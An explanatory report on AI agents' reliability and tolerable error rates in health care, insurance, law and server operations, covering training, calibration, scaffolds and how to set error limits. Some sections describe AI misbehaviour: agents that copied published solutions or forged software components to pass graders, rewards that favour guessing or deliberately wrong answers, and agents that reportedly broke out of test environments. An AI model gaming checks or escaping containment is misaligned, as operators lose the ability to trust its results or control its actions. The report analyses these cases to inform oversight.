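# Reliability and Error Margins for AI Agents in High-Stakes Work

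## Agents and the high-stakes work they now do

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it take actions over several steps, such as querying a database, filing a form or restarting a server. In 2025 and 2026, hospitals, insurers, law firms and cloud operators used agents in their work, sometimes for tasks where an error can make a person lose money, a legal claim or medical treatment. An agent's reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it performs, and how limited the harm is when it fails. Its tolerable error rate, also called the error margin, is the highest rate of errors of a given severity that the people responsible will accept. Whoever deploys an agent has to set that rate and then find evidence that the agent stays under it.

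### One task, step by step

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text, one fragment at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and then adjust it so that its continuations are useful answers to requests. On its own it only produces text, so it cannot open a file or send a payment. The software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, provides those abilities. It holds the model's instructions, offers it a list of tools, carries out the tool calls, stores what happened and checks results. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model paired with a harness, and argue that its quality depends on how the two work together, not just on the model.

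Microsoft sells an agent for running servers called Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running). Microsoft's documentation includes a short illustrative task. At 3:47 a.m., an alarm reports that a web application is using too much memory. The scaffold gives the model the alert, its instructions and the list of tools. The model outputs a request to query the monitoring system. The scaffold runs the query, which shows that memory use is at 94% and has climbed for two hours, and adds the result to the text. The model runs again on this longer text and requests the deployment history, which shows no recent release. A search of the agent's stored notes finds a similar fault that a restart fixed. The model then outputs a proposal to restart the application, with supporting evidence, and the scaffold stops and shows the on-call engineer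 two buttons, approve and deny. The engineer approves, the scaffold sends the command, a new reading shows memory use at 42%, and the agent closes the incident.

Agents differ a great deal in their tools and instructions, but they all run some version of a loop in which they read, choose a tool, act, observe the result and repeat. Guo and colleagues treat this loop as what separates an agent from a single question to a chatbot, or from a fixed script that does the same thing whatever it meets. The loop also lets errors spread, because whatever the first query returns, right or wrong, stays in the text and affects everything the model outputs afterwards. The last step of Microsoft's example has a gap as well. A reading of 42% confirms that the symptom has gone, but the cause may remain. If the application has a memory leak, the alarm will go off again, and the agent's notes will now include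 another case in which a restart appeared to work.

### Training by trial and reward

Developers were already running language models in loops like this in 2023, but the models tended to go wrong after a few steps. Reinforcement-learning post-training did much to lengthen the runs. In this stage, a model that has finished its training on text attempts tasks many times. Developers score each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards the attempts that earned reward. Often the score is a verifiable reward, computed by an automatic check that the code passes its tests or the answer matches the known one. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the best-known early result, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. Such models work through a problem at length before answering, and they often correct a bad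 step and try another. This matters for agents because a task of forty steps offers forty chances to make a mistake, and a model that never recovers will rarely reach the end. Developers have since begun training models within the agent loop. Guo and colleagues write that developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors by letting them practise in interactive environments. The method has reached regulated work too. Amazon says it applies reinforcement learning to health-care data and guidelines for Amazon Connect Health, a product for medical administration. Training of this kind also changes which errors remain and how easily a person notices them.

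### What makes work high-stakes

Whether work is high-stakes depends on three properties. Severity is how much harm a single wrong action does. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the action, how soon, and how much money or effort it takes. Scale is how many cases the same agent handles, and how fast.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by authors from companies, universities and civil society, includes both severity and reversibility among its three factors. It rates the stakes as high where an agent can reach sensitive financial data, works in a regulated high-risk field, affects someone's health or safety, or can alter critical code. Its examples of irreversible actions are starting a financial transaction, deleting or overwriting data, and sending a communication. Work in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, counts as reversible.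 The third factor is affordances, meaning the agent's own equipment: persistent memory, a free choice of tools, and extended planning. Affordances are sensible to consider when designing a monitor, but scale is more useful for setting an error margin, because estimating how many people will be harmed requires multiplying the error rate by the volume of work.

Microsoft reports that its own teams' copy of the server agent handled more than 35,000 incidents in nine months, or roughly 130 a day (AbdulAziz, 2026, *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows*). If one in a thousand had gone wrong, a rate invented here for illustration, there would have been about 35 bad outcomes. When many offices use the same agent, a single misread rule can also make it get every case under that rule wrong until somebody notices, whereas a clerk who misreads the rule gets only their own cases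 wrong.

How much harm an agent's error can do depends on how its output is used, not just on the type of output. Partnership on AI lists summarising content as a low-stakes example, which is fair for a news digest. But HLTH (2026) reports that Advocate Health, an American hospital group, has an agent that summarises a patient's history, medications and progress notes for the pharmacists who verify medication orders. A summary that leaves out an allergy could gravely harm the patient, even though the agent only writes text.

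### Approved output and final action

The pharmacist in that example still verifies the order. When a person must approve an agent's output in this way, an error does harm only if that person misses it. Other agents' outputs take effect immediately, without human review, so the agent's error rate is the rate at which wrong actions happen, unless an automatic check stops them.

Azure SRE Agent can work with or without prior human approval, depending on its run mode. Microsoft's guide to run modes explains that in Review mode the agent proposes actions for a person to approve, while in Autonomous mode it acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for test systems and daily health checks. The defaults only partly follow this advice. A new agent starts in Review mode, but that setting is only a fallback, and each incident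 response plan starts in Autonomous mode unless the customer changes it. In an October 2025 update, Microsoft had described an agent that by default never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval. A customer who remembers that description and has not checked the settings could be mistaken about whether their agent needs approval to act.

Review mode does not hold every action for approval either. The approve and deny buttons appear for operations on Azure infrastructure, but the agent can send emails and chat messages and query outside data sources without approval, unless the customer adds separate controls. So in Microsoft's example, a person has to approve a restart, which causes perhaps 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, but the agent can send an email, which Partnership on AI counts as irreversible, without approval. In either mode, the agent cannot run delete commands or access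 the store that holds passwords and keys. Because the rules differ by action, it is better to ask a vendor for lists of what the agent does alone, what waits for a person, and what it cannot do at all than to ask only whether there is a human in the loop.

Approval is also a stronger check in some cases than in others. The engineer woken at 3:47 sees a few lines of evidence that the agent selected, and would have to open other systems to find out what it left out. The number of errors reviewers catch in such conditions has to be measured, because a signature on each case shows only that someone approved it.

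### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Agents probably act with the most independence in server operations. AbdulAziz credits Microsoft's agent with saving over 50,000 developer hours, and says that one product group cut its average time to contain a live incident from 40.5 hours to 3 minutes. These are a vendor's figures for its own product. The phrase "handled autonomously" is also loose, because AbdulAziz describes uses that range from helping with an investigation to making repairs without a person, and does not break the 35,000 incidents down between them. The closest measure of quality is that 89% of responses from engineers in another group were positive about the agent's diagnoses. This is some evidence of quality, but engineers can be satisfied with a wrong diagnosis.

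In American health care, much of agents' early work concerns prior authorization, the consent a clinic must get from an insurer before certain treatments and scans. MUSC Health, a hospital system in South Carolina, uses agents from the software company Notable to complete 40% of its authorizations with no human involvement, according to its digital chief, Crystal Broj, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Prior authorizations, patient check-ins*. The agent works in the insurer's web portal and, if the insurer agrees, enters the authorization code in the patient's record so that staff can schedule the scan. If the insurer refuses, a person handles the case. The agent takes about one minute to do a job that otherwise takes about 30.

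Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, is testing automation on the insurer's side, in the review of coverage requests. Its WISeR pilot started in six states in January 2026 and covers a short list of services, including skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. Technology companies review the requests. The *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, uses the term "enhanced technology" rather than "agent". The aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible, but a human clinician must review every refusal. The companies have an incentive to refuse because they earn their fee on refusals that stand, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. CMS counters this with audits, lower pay for inaccurate decisions, and recovery of the fee when a patient or doctor wins an appeal.

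The rule protects patients from wrongful refusals by the machine more than from wrongful approvals. CMS chose these services partly because they can hurt patients who do not need them, so a mistaken approval may end in an unnecessary operation. No clinician has to see a request before it is approved, though the audits may find such cases later.

Insurance claims show a similar tendency. In July 2025, Allianz launched a system in Australia for claims over food that spoils in a power cut, nearly all of them for 500 Australian dollars or less. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, seven agents plan the steps, guard the data, check the cover, compare the claim with weather records, look for fraud, work out the payment and write a summary for a claims handler. They finish in less than five minutes, and the handler then makes the decision. An Allianz executive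 says that "payout decisions are never automated". Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, last updated in March 2026, describes a narrower safeguard, in which potential rejections go to experienced staff. The two statements can both be true, but if only the second now holds, the agents' approvals are final. An outsider cannot tell from the wording whether that is the case. In German pet insurance, Allianz processed 49.7% of claims in 2025 with no person involved. It used document-reading software that it does not describe as an agent, and it sends cases to staff when the system is uncertain.

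The best account of agents in legal filings comes from a regulator, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). In May 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm in England and Wales to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover small debts through the courts. It may take no step that the client has not approved, and it cannot propose case law, which language models are prone to invent. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces. By the summer of 2026 clients had started more than 600 claims, by the firm's own count. Slaughter and May, a London law firm, describes Garfield's first reported court victory, in a dispute over £7,000 in unpaid fees. The system prepared the claim, the reply to the counterclaim and four witness statements, and a human barrister argued the case. Although the approval rule is strict on paper,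 the person approving is often a small business owner who came to Garfield to avoid the cost of a lawyer and who may not recognise a badly drafted claim. Much of the protection therefore depends on the solicitors and how many filings they read. The SRA required closer oversight in the launch phase but did not publish a figure.

Banks have been more cautious. Large American banks are limiting how long their agents may run, barring them from critical systems and planning how to shut them off, after agents from several AI companies broke out of test environments, according to *Banky se obávají AI agentů. I svých vlastních*, a summary of Reuters reporting by the Czech broadcaster ČT24. Utah, by contrast, is piloting an AI system that renews some prescriptions.

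Most of these operators publish what they saved. AbdulAziz reports hours, Allianz days and MUSC Health minutes, but none of the three reports a rate of wrong actions. Reported accuracy figures can come from very small samples. *Implementation and Evaluation of an AI-Based Prior Authorization Assistant* describes a tool at Duke Health, in North Carolina, that scored 100% on 30 past cases for the drug Ocrevus. That is a good result, but an assistant that gets one case in twenty wrong would have about a one-in-five chance of matching it. Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch the kinds they consistently approve to Autonomous mode. This shows whether the agent and its reviewer agree on the cases that came up in those weeks. A rare and serious error may not be among them, and if it is, the reviewer may approve it. Anyone about to remove the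 approve button, or to judge a colleague's decision to remove it, has to work out how often the agent can be allowed to be wrong and how anyone would know when it is.

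## What reinforcement learning and scaffolding do to an agent's errors

The kinds of mistakes an agent makes depend on how developers trained the model and on the scaffold, the software they put around it. Reinforcement-learning post-training makes a model succeed more often at tasks that a program can check. It also tends to leave the model sounding confident when it is wrong, and it can reinforce work that passes the check without doing the job. A scaffold can eliminate some errors and introduce others.

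### One training step

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, describe a widely used training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The training software gives the model one task and collects several attempts at it, say eight. An automatic check scores each attempt 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The software then computes each attempt's advantage, which is how far its score lies above or below the average of the group:

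advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The software then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the failed ones less likely. It repeats this with other tasks, many thousands of times.

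The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so if an agent doesn't check the patient's record but still gets the right answer, training makes skipping the check more likely, along with everything else in that attempt. Training also seldom corrects rare errors, which may be the ones that matter most in high-stakes work. When all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. An error that occurs once in a thousand attempts is missing from more than 99% of groups of eight.

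The procedure raises the chance that a single attempt passes the check, known as pass@1, because it maximises that chance directly. The more general pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds.

### New ability, or old ability concentrated

A 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, started a dispute about what this gain consists of. Yue and colleagues compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when each model had one or a few attempts at a problem, but the base models overtook them when each had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach.

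An invented example shows how both results can hold at once. Before training, a model solves each of 100 tasks on 30% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 30%, and with 16 attempts it solves nearly every task at least once. After training, it solves 70 of the tasks every time and the other 30 never. Its pass@1 has risen from 30% to 70%, while its pass@16 has fallen from nearly 100% to 70%.

Later papers reported different results. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for longer and on a wider mix of tasks, and reported that it solved problems the starting model failed on every attempt. Wen and colleagues, also in 2025, objected to the measure, because a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer to a maths problem through faulty reasoning. When they counted only correct answers reached by sound reasoning, the trained models still did better than the starting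 models. The answer probably depends on the length of training and the tasks used, so neither side's results settle the question for a commercial model whose training outsiders can't inspect.

Someone deploying an agent benefits from the gain in pass@1 either way, because an agent that sends a payment gets one attempt. But concentration also makes errors repeatable. In the invented example, rerunning the trained model on one of the 30 failed tasks will produce another failure, and perhaps the same wrong answer, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that the answer is right.

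There is a theoretical reason to expect some narrowing, since the reward gives the model no incentive to keep alternative solutions. Ma and colleagues overstate this when they claim to prove that a model trained this way must, at the optimum, put all its probability on a single attempt. If a task has several correct solutions, a model that spreads its attempts among them scores just as well.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, measured how little variety can remain in a trained model's answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 25,000 medical cases, each with several plausible diagnoses, and drew three separate answers per case. On a scale where 1 means that all the answers differ, the ordinarily trained model scored 0.62. A version that they rewarded for listing three different diagnoses in a single response scored 1.00, and its lists covered more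 of the accepted diagnoses (0.79 against 0.62). However, its first answer was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the ordinarily trained model. The second model would suit a doctor who wants a list of things to rule out, but an agent that must act on one diagnosis would do better with the first. The main comparison leaves out the untrained model sampled in the same way, so it doesn't show how much of the sameness came from training.

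### Why a 1-or-0 reward teaches guessing

Suppose an agent has narrowed a billing code down to four candidates and cannot tell them apart. If it stops and asks a person, the check gives it 0. If it picks a code at random, it is right a quarter of the time and averages 0.25. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. The group calculation has the same effect. If two of eight attempts guess correctly, an attempt that asked for help gets −0.6, the same as an attempt that gave a wrong code. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) identifies this incentive to guess as the flaw in the standard reward. In a clinic, a wrong code and a request for help have very different consequences, but training scores them the same.

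One remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, analyse a scheme from earlier work by Kalai and colleagues, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t). Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. To make a model abstain below 90% confidence, the penalty has to be 9 points; for 99.9%, it is 999. But the scheme works only as well as the model's estimates of its chance of being right, and ordinary training makes those estimates less accurate.

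### The loss of calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. Ordinary 1-or-0 training raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37. But the remaining calibration error equals the share of wrong answers, and the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A model that claimed near-certainty about everything would produce these numbers.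 On six other sets of questions, accuracy barely changed and calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46, again equal to the share of wrong answers. In fairness to ordinary training, the researchers asked this model for its confidence only at test time and had never trained it to give one.

Ma and colleagues tracked this change while training another small model on maths problems and testing it on a competition exam. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration error, counting only overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The models they examined were already badly overconfident before reinforcement learning, which made the problem worse. Human reviewers lose a useful cue as a result, because low confidence no longer marks the doubtful cases.

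The remedy that Damani and colleagues propose is to make the model give a confidence q, between 0 and 1, with every answer, and to subtract the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. At full confidence, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. At 50% confidence, the scores are 0.75 and −0.25. For the agent with four billing codes, claiming certainty has an expected reward of −0.5, while reporting 25% confidence has one of about 0.06. A model that reports its true chance p of being right has an expected reward of p², so finding better answers still raises its reward. Trained this way, the model kept nearly all its accuracy (62.1%), and its calibration error fell to 0.03. On the six unfamiliar sets the error was 0.21, much better than with ordinary training but still large for a bank or a hospital. Because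 p² is never negative, the reward still gives the model no reason to stop and ask. The model learns to report how unsure it is, which is useful only if the scaffold or a person acts on that report.

Tan and colleagues show that some plausible versions of such a reward can give a model a higher expected score for answering wrongly on purpose than for making an honest attempt. For example, if the weight on the squared gap is doubled, a model with a 25% chance of being right expects −0.125 from an honest attempt, but exactly 0 from a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero. The version that Damani and colleagues chose does not have this flaw. Tan and colleagues also report the behaviour in training runs on ordinary datasets.

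Ma and colleagues argue that combining the rewards for correctness and calibration creates another problem, because the two adjustments partly cancel. Training an overconfident model to give more correct answers also tends to raise its confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. In their method, the model writes its reasoning and answer first and its confidence afterwards, and the training software scores the two parts separately and adjusts each using only its own score. The target for the confidence draws on the share of the whole group of attempts that succeeded, which is a steadier signal than one success or failure. Across five maths benchmarks, calibration error fell from 0.435 in the starting model to 0.128. Accuracy was level with ordinary training and 4.3 points above the method of Damani and colleagues.

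That last figure can be consistent with the proof by Damani and colleagues that their calibration term does not reduce accuracy. The proof concerns where training ends up if it runs perfectly, and the conflict that Ma and colleagues describe slows training on the way there. Tan and colleagues object that the separated method lacks a guarantee of its own, because it scores confidence by the absolute difference from the target instead of the squared difference. When the target is a single outcome, a model with a 70% chance of being right gets its best expected score by reporting 100%. Using the group's success rate as the target reduces this problem but does not remove it.

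A buyer usually cannot retrain the model but can train a second one to predict when the first will be wrong. Damani and colleagues also tested this approach and got a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the unfamiliar questions, close to the results of their own method, though it requires running two models. All these results come from small models answering one question at a time. It is not known whether they carry over to a large model's confidence that a forty-step task succeeded, so an operator should measure calibration on the agent's own cases.

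### Work that passes the check and is still wrong

Reward hacking is earning the reward without doing the task. Training reinforces any attempt that passes the check, so any behavior the check doesn't detect can become a habit. For example, if an agent is rewarded when an insurer approves a treatment request, requests that exaggerate the patient's symptoms would earn the reward at least as often as honest ones.

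The best-documented cases come from software tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt a benchmark in which agents repair real programs and hidden tests grade the repairs. In an earlier round, one leading model had copied published solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those still passed with GitHub blocked. With the network closed, some agents that needed a missing software component forged one. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so on three of 642 tasks, and other models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, did too. Each repair that used a forged component passed when the grader ran in the agent's own workspace but failed when the researchers graded it in a clean copy.

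The models tested were already trained, so the results cannot show that training caused the behaviour. But developers train coding agents in environments of the same design, and Dan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models tampered with their reward during training. A weak check can also pass an honest attempt that is wrong. One of the original tasks asked for a cache, a store of recent results, and its tests accepted a version that never stored anything. Other checks are too strict. The tests for 141 tasks required something that the instructions never mentioned, which would penalise correct work in training.

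Outside programming, checks often measure the form of an agent's work. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which agents collect trade records. Its automatic scorer gave the same score, 0.987 out of 1, to a correct set of records and to an invented set with tidy paperwork. An empty file with tidy paperwork scored 0.648, while a contradictory cover note lowered the score of correct records by 0.398. An agent trained against such a scorer would learn to produce tidy paperwork, whether or not its records were correct.

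These errors are hard to catch later because they have already passed the check that should stop them. If an operator accepts an agent using the same check that trained it, the test is nearly circular. The operator has to compare the agent's work with the facts, such as whether the money arrived or the record matches the patient, and the agent must not be able to alter the evidence.

### Which parts of a scaffold change errors

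The trade-records benchmark also shows how much a scaffold can reduce errors. In its standard form, ordinary program code fetched every page of data, retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. On one task, seven models of very different strength all produced identical, perfect files. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues made the models do those steps themselves, four remained perfect, GPT-4o averaged 0.40 and two scored zero. They traced GPT-4o's failures to a request for page 0 of the data, although numbering starts at 1. In 30 further runs, it succeeded in all 14 where it tried a different number and failed in all 16 where it did not. Using fixed code for steps that follow a known rule can remove a whole class of errors like this one.

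Other parts of a scaffold help the model with steps that only the model can do. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares three scaffolds on the same programming tasks. The first had no retries and no checks. The second shortened the text the model had to read, simplified its tools and retried failed tool calls. The third added a self-check after each step, a detector for repeated actions, validation of outputs, and the ability to return to any of the last ten saved states. One model, GLM-5.1, solved 52.5% of the tasks with the first scaffold, 56.5% with the second and 65.5% with the third. Each new scaffold changed several parts at once, so it is unclear which one helped most.

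Some of these parts are riskier outside programming. Retrying after a timeout is harmless for a search but may pay an invoice twice. Returning to a saved state restores files but cannot unsend an email. Shortening the text can remove a line about an allergy. A scaffold can also cause failures unrelated to the model's judgement. Two of the scaffolds that Dan and colleagues tested supplied a different version of a program from the one the grader used, which caused 13 attempts to crash.

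### How much the scaffold matters

Measurements of the overall effect disagree widely. In a fourth study, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered hypotheses and ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of research questions that require web searches and file reading. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also tested three models on tau-bench, which simulates customer service.

| Study | Tasks | Scaffolds | Change in one model's score |
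|---|---|---|---|
| Starace | GAIA, 86 harder questions | 3 | 6 to 28 points |
| Zhang, Motaali and colleagues | tau-bench, 15 tasks | 4 | up to 27 points |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | 3 | 8.5 to 13 points |
| Dan and colleagues | SWE-Bench Pro V2, 642 tasks | 3 | 0.9 to 7.5 points |

The largest gaps are also the least certain. Starace's 28-point gap is for Claude Opus 4.7, which answered 56% of the harder questions in a simple loop and 84% when separate planning and reviewing roles guided it. The simple loop had different tools, however, so the loop alone may not explain the gap. Starace also left out attempts that broke because of a fault in the provider's service, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. On tau-bench, the 27-point gap amounts to four tasks out of 15, each attempted once, and the researchers found no significant difference.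 Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose models with nearly equal scores and scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate, which was bound to make the scaffold look more important than the model.

Dan and colleagues tested three models with three scaffolds on far more tasks and found smaller scaffold effects, as the gaps in the table show. This is partly because two of the models solved at least 95% of the tasks whatever the scaffold, which left little room to improve. The scaffolds were also all competent general-purpose ones. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task, with most of the rest varying from run to run. These shares aren't comparable to the gaps in points. Most of the variation between single attempts comes from task difficulty and luck, so a scaffold can explain little of it and still change a model's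 score substantially. On tau-bench, the scaffold explained only about 3% of the variance but shifted one model's score by those 27 points.

The choice of scaffold accounts for very little of the variance, but it has a large relative effect on the failure rate, which is what matters for an error margin. Kimi K3 failed 2.3% of tasks in its best scaffold and 4.0% in its worst, an increase of about three quarters. For Inkling, the weakest of the three models, the failure rate nearly doubled, from 8.4% to 15.9%.

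No single scaffold is good for every model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got its best result on Starace's harder questions, 86%, when it had to write a full plan before acting. With the same scaffold, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 22.6% on the easier questions, about 23 points below its best. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this.

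### Approving the combination

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks to estimate how well rankings based on such scores would hold up on new tasks of the same kind, where 1 means perfectly. For fixed pairs of model and scaffold, the figure was between 0.935 and 0.994. For models alone, judged across scaffolds, it fell as low as 0.148, and on that benchmark even an unlimited number of extra tasks would have raised it only to 0.153, because more testing in one scaffold cannot show how a model would behave in another. The paper also found absolute scores to be considerably less reliable than rankings, so a dependable ranking does not guarantee a dependable error rate.

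They also found that a new scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without changing its average score. If an operator swaps scaffolds and the score stays the same, the agent may still make different errors, including serious ones in cases it used to handle well.

Approval should therefore cover a fixed combination of model and scaffold. If a vendor says only that its product runs on a well-known model, the operator still doesn't know what the scaffold does. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a disclosure card that would record the scaffold's details: the tools and their limits, what text the model sees, the rules for retries and stopping, the checks, the logs, and the points where a person must approve. The same record should include the model's exact version and reasoning setting, though some models' versions cannot be fixed. Starace could fix the version of most models in the study,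 but Google offered Gemini 3.1 Pro only under a preview name with no dated version behind it. An operator who approves an agent built on such a model cannot ensure that it keeps using the version that passed the tests.

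## Setting the tolerable error rate

Before testing an agent, whoever approves it should decide how often it may be wrong, because a limit chosen afterwards tends to be close to the agent's score. They should list the ways the agent can fail, sort the failures by severity, choose a unit for counting them, and then set a tolerable rate for each severity class.

Suppose a clinic wants an agent to take over the 50,000 repeat prescriptions its staff renew each year. The staff make 2 serious errors per 10,000 renewals, or 10 a year. The clinic will tolerate 1 per 10,000 from the agent, or an average of 5 a year. If the agent's true rate were exactly at that limit, chance alone would still produce eight or more serious errors in about 13% of years.

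### Listing failures and sorting them by severity

Engineers have long listed failures with a method called failure mode and effects analysis, which Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) adapt to AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. For each way a system can fail, the analyst lists the likely causes, the signals that would reveal the failure and the controls that would prevent or limit it. One row in the clinic's list might be "renews a drug that a hospital specialist stopped last week". The cause is a hospital letter that has not reached the patient's record, the signal is a mismatch with the pharmacy's list, and the control is to hold every case with a recent hospital visit.

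Pan and colleagues count some correct results as failures. Under their scheme, an agent fails if it opens records it has no permission to see, even if it renews the right drug, or if it reaches the right answer from an invented premise. It succeeds if it passes a case to a person because it lacks grounds for a decision. This is sensible, but the number of cases an agent can pass on also needs a limit, since an agent that passed on every case would have a perfect record and save the clinic nothing.

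Severity depends on what happens to the patient, so the same mistake can belong in different classes. A hay-fever tablet that arrives three days late is a nuisance, while the same delay with insulin can kill. The clinic's classes, again invented, could look like this:

| Class | Example | Limit per 10,000 renewals | Limit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Wrong dose of a blood thinner, or insulin renewed too late | 1 | 5 |
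| Moderate | Blood-pressure tablets renewed several days late | 20 | 100 |
| Minor | Renewal sent to the wrong branch of a pharmacy | 100 | 500 |

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose the clinic tries two agents on 10,000 renewals each. The first makes 120 errors, 1 of them serious, for an accuracy of 98.8%. The second makes 50 errors, 10 of them serious, for an accuracy of 99.5%. A buyer who compared only accuracy would choose the second agent, which makes ten times as many serious errors as the clinic tolerates.

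Real accuracy figures also depend on which errors are counted. In a 2003 observational study of 50 American pharmacies, Flynn, Barker and Carnahan found 77 errors among 4,481 filled prescriptions, an accuracy of 98.3%. They judged only 5 of the errors clinically important, and counting only those gives an accuracy of about 99.9%. Anyone who quotes an accuracy figure for people or agents has to say which errors it includes.

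Pan and colleagues suggest a simple measure of risk that takes in severity:

risk ≈ probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

This measure is better than accuracy, but it combines how often an error happens with how much it costs, and an operator may want to keep those separate. An error that happens once in 100 cases and costs $100 has a risk of $1 per case, and so does an error that happens once in a million cases and costs $1 million. A business can treat the first as a running expense, but the second might close it. Setting a separate limit for each class of error avoids this problem, because the clinic cannot then offset extra serious errors by sending fewer prescriptions to the wrong branch.

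### Per case, per hour or per year

An error count means little without a measure of how much work the agent did. Pan and colleagues show this with data from four companies that tested self-driving cars on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Together the companies reported 479 times when a car left autonomous mode, but they rank differently by total count than by events per mile. For agents, the equivalent of mileage could be cases, hours of work or tool calls, and few operators publish any of these.

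A rate per case suits separate decisions, such as renewals or claims, and a rate per hour suits continuous monitoring, such as watching a server. A yearly limit caps the total harm, which can grow with volume under a rate per case. If the clinic doubled its volume to 100,000 renewals, the agent could make 10 serious errors a year and still meet its limit of 1 per 10,000. As many patients would then be harmed as today, so the clinic should write down both a rate per case and a yearly limit, and review them when the volume changes.

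### The numbers older industries use

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic systems that keep machinery and plants safe, such as a device that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) and gives each a band of failure rates, measured per demand for systems called on no more than once a year and per hour for systems that work more often or all the time.

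| Level | Chance of a dangerous failure per demand | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The clinic's limit of 1 in 10,000 per case looks like SIL 3 in the per-demand column. But the agent works all year, so its errors should be judged by the hourly column. Five serious errors a year come to about one every 1,750 hours, which is 57 times as often as even SIL 1 allows. A vendor who bases a claim of "SIL 3 reliability" for a busy agent on its success rate per case is using the wrong column.

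Aviation's best-known target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of their Princeton research on agent reliability, cites it as an example of what safety-critical industries demand. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains the target's origin in AMC 25.1309, its guidance for large aeroplanes. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident per 10 million hours from all system failures together. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, a number the guidance describes as arbitrary, and divided the allowance equally among them. The one-in-a-billion target therefore applies to each kind of failure, and the target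 for the whole aircraft is a hundred times looser. Limits are also looser for less severe failures, at one in 10 million hours for those classed as hazardous and one in 100,000 for those classed as major.

An operator can copy this method by starting from the harm that people accept now, deciding how much of it the new system may cause, and dividing that amount among the failures on the list. If the clinic lists ten kinds of serious error, the allowance for each averages half an error a year.

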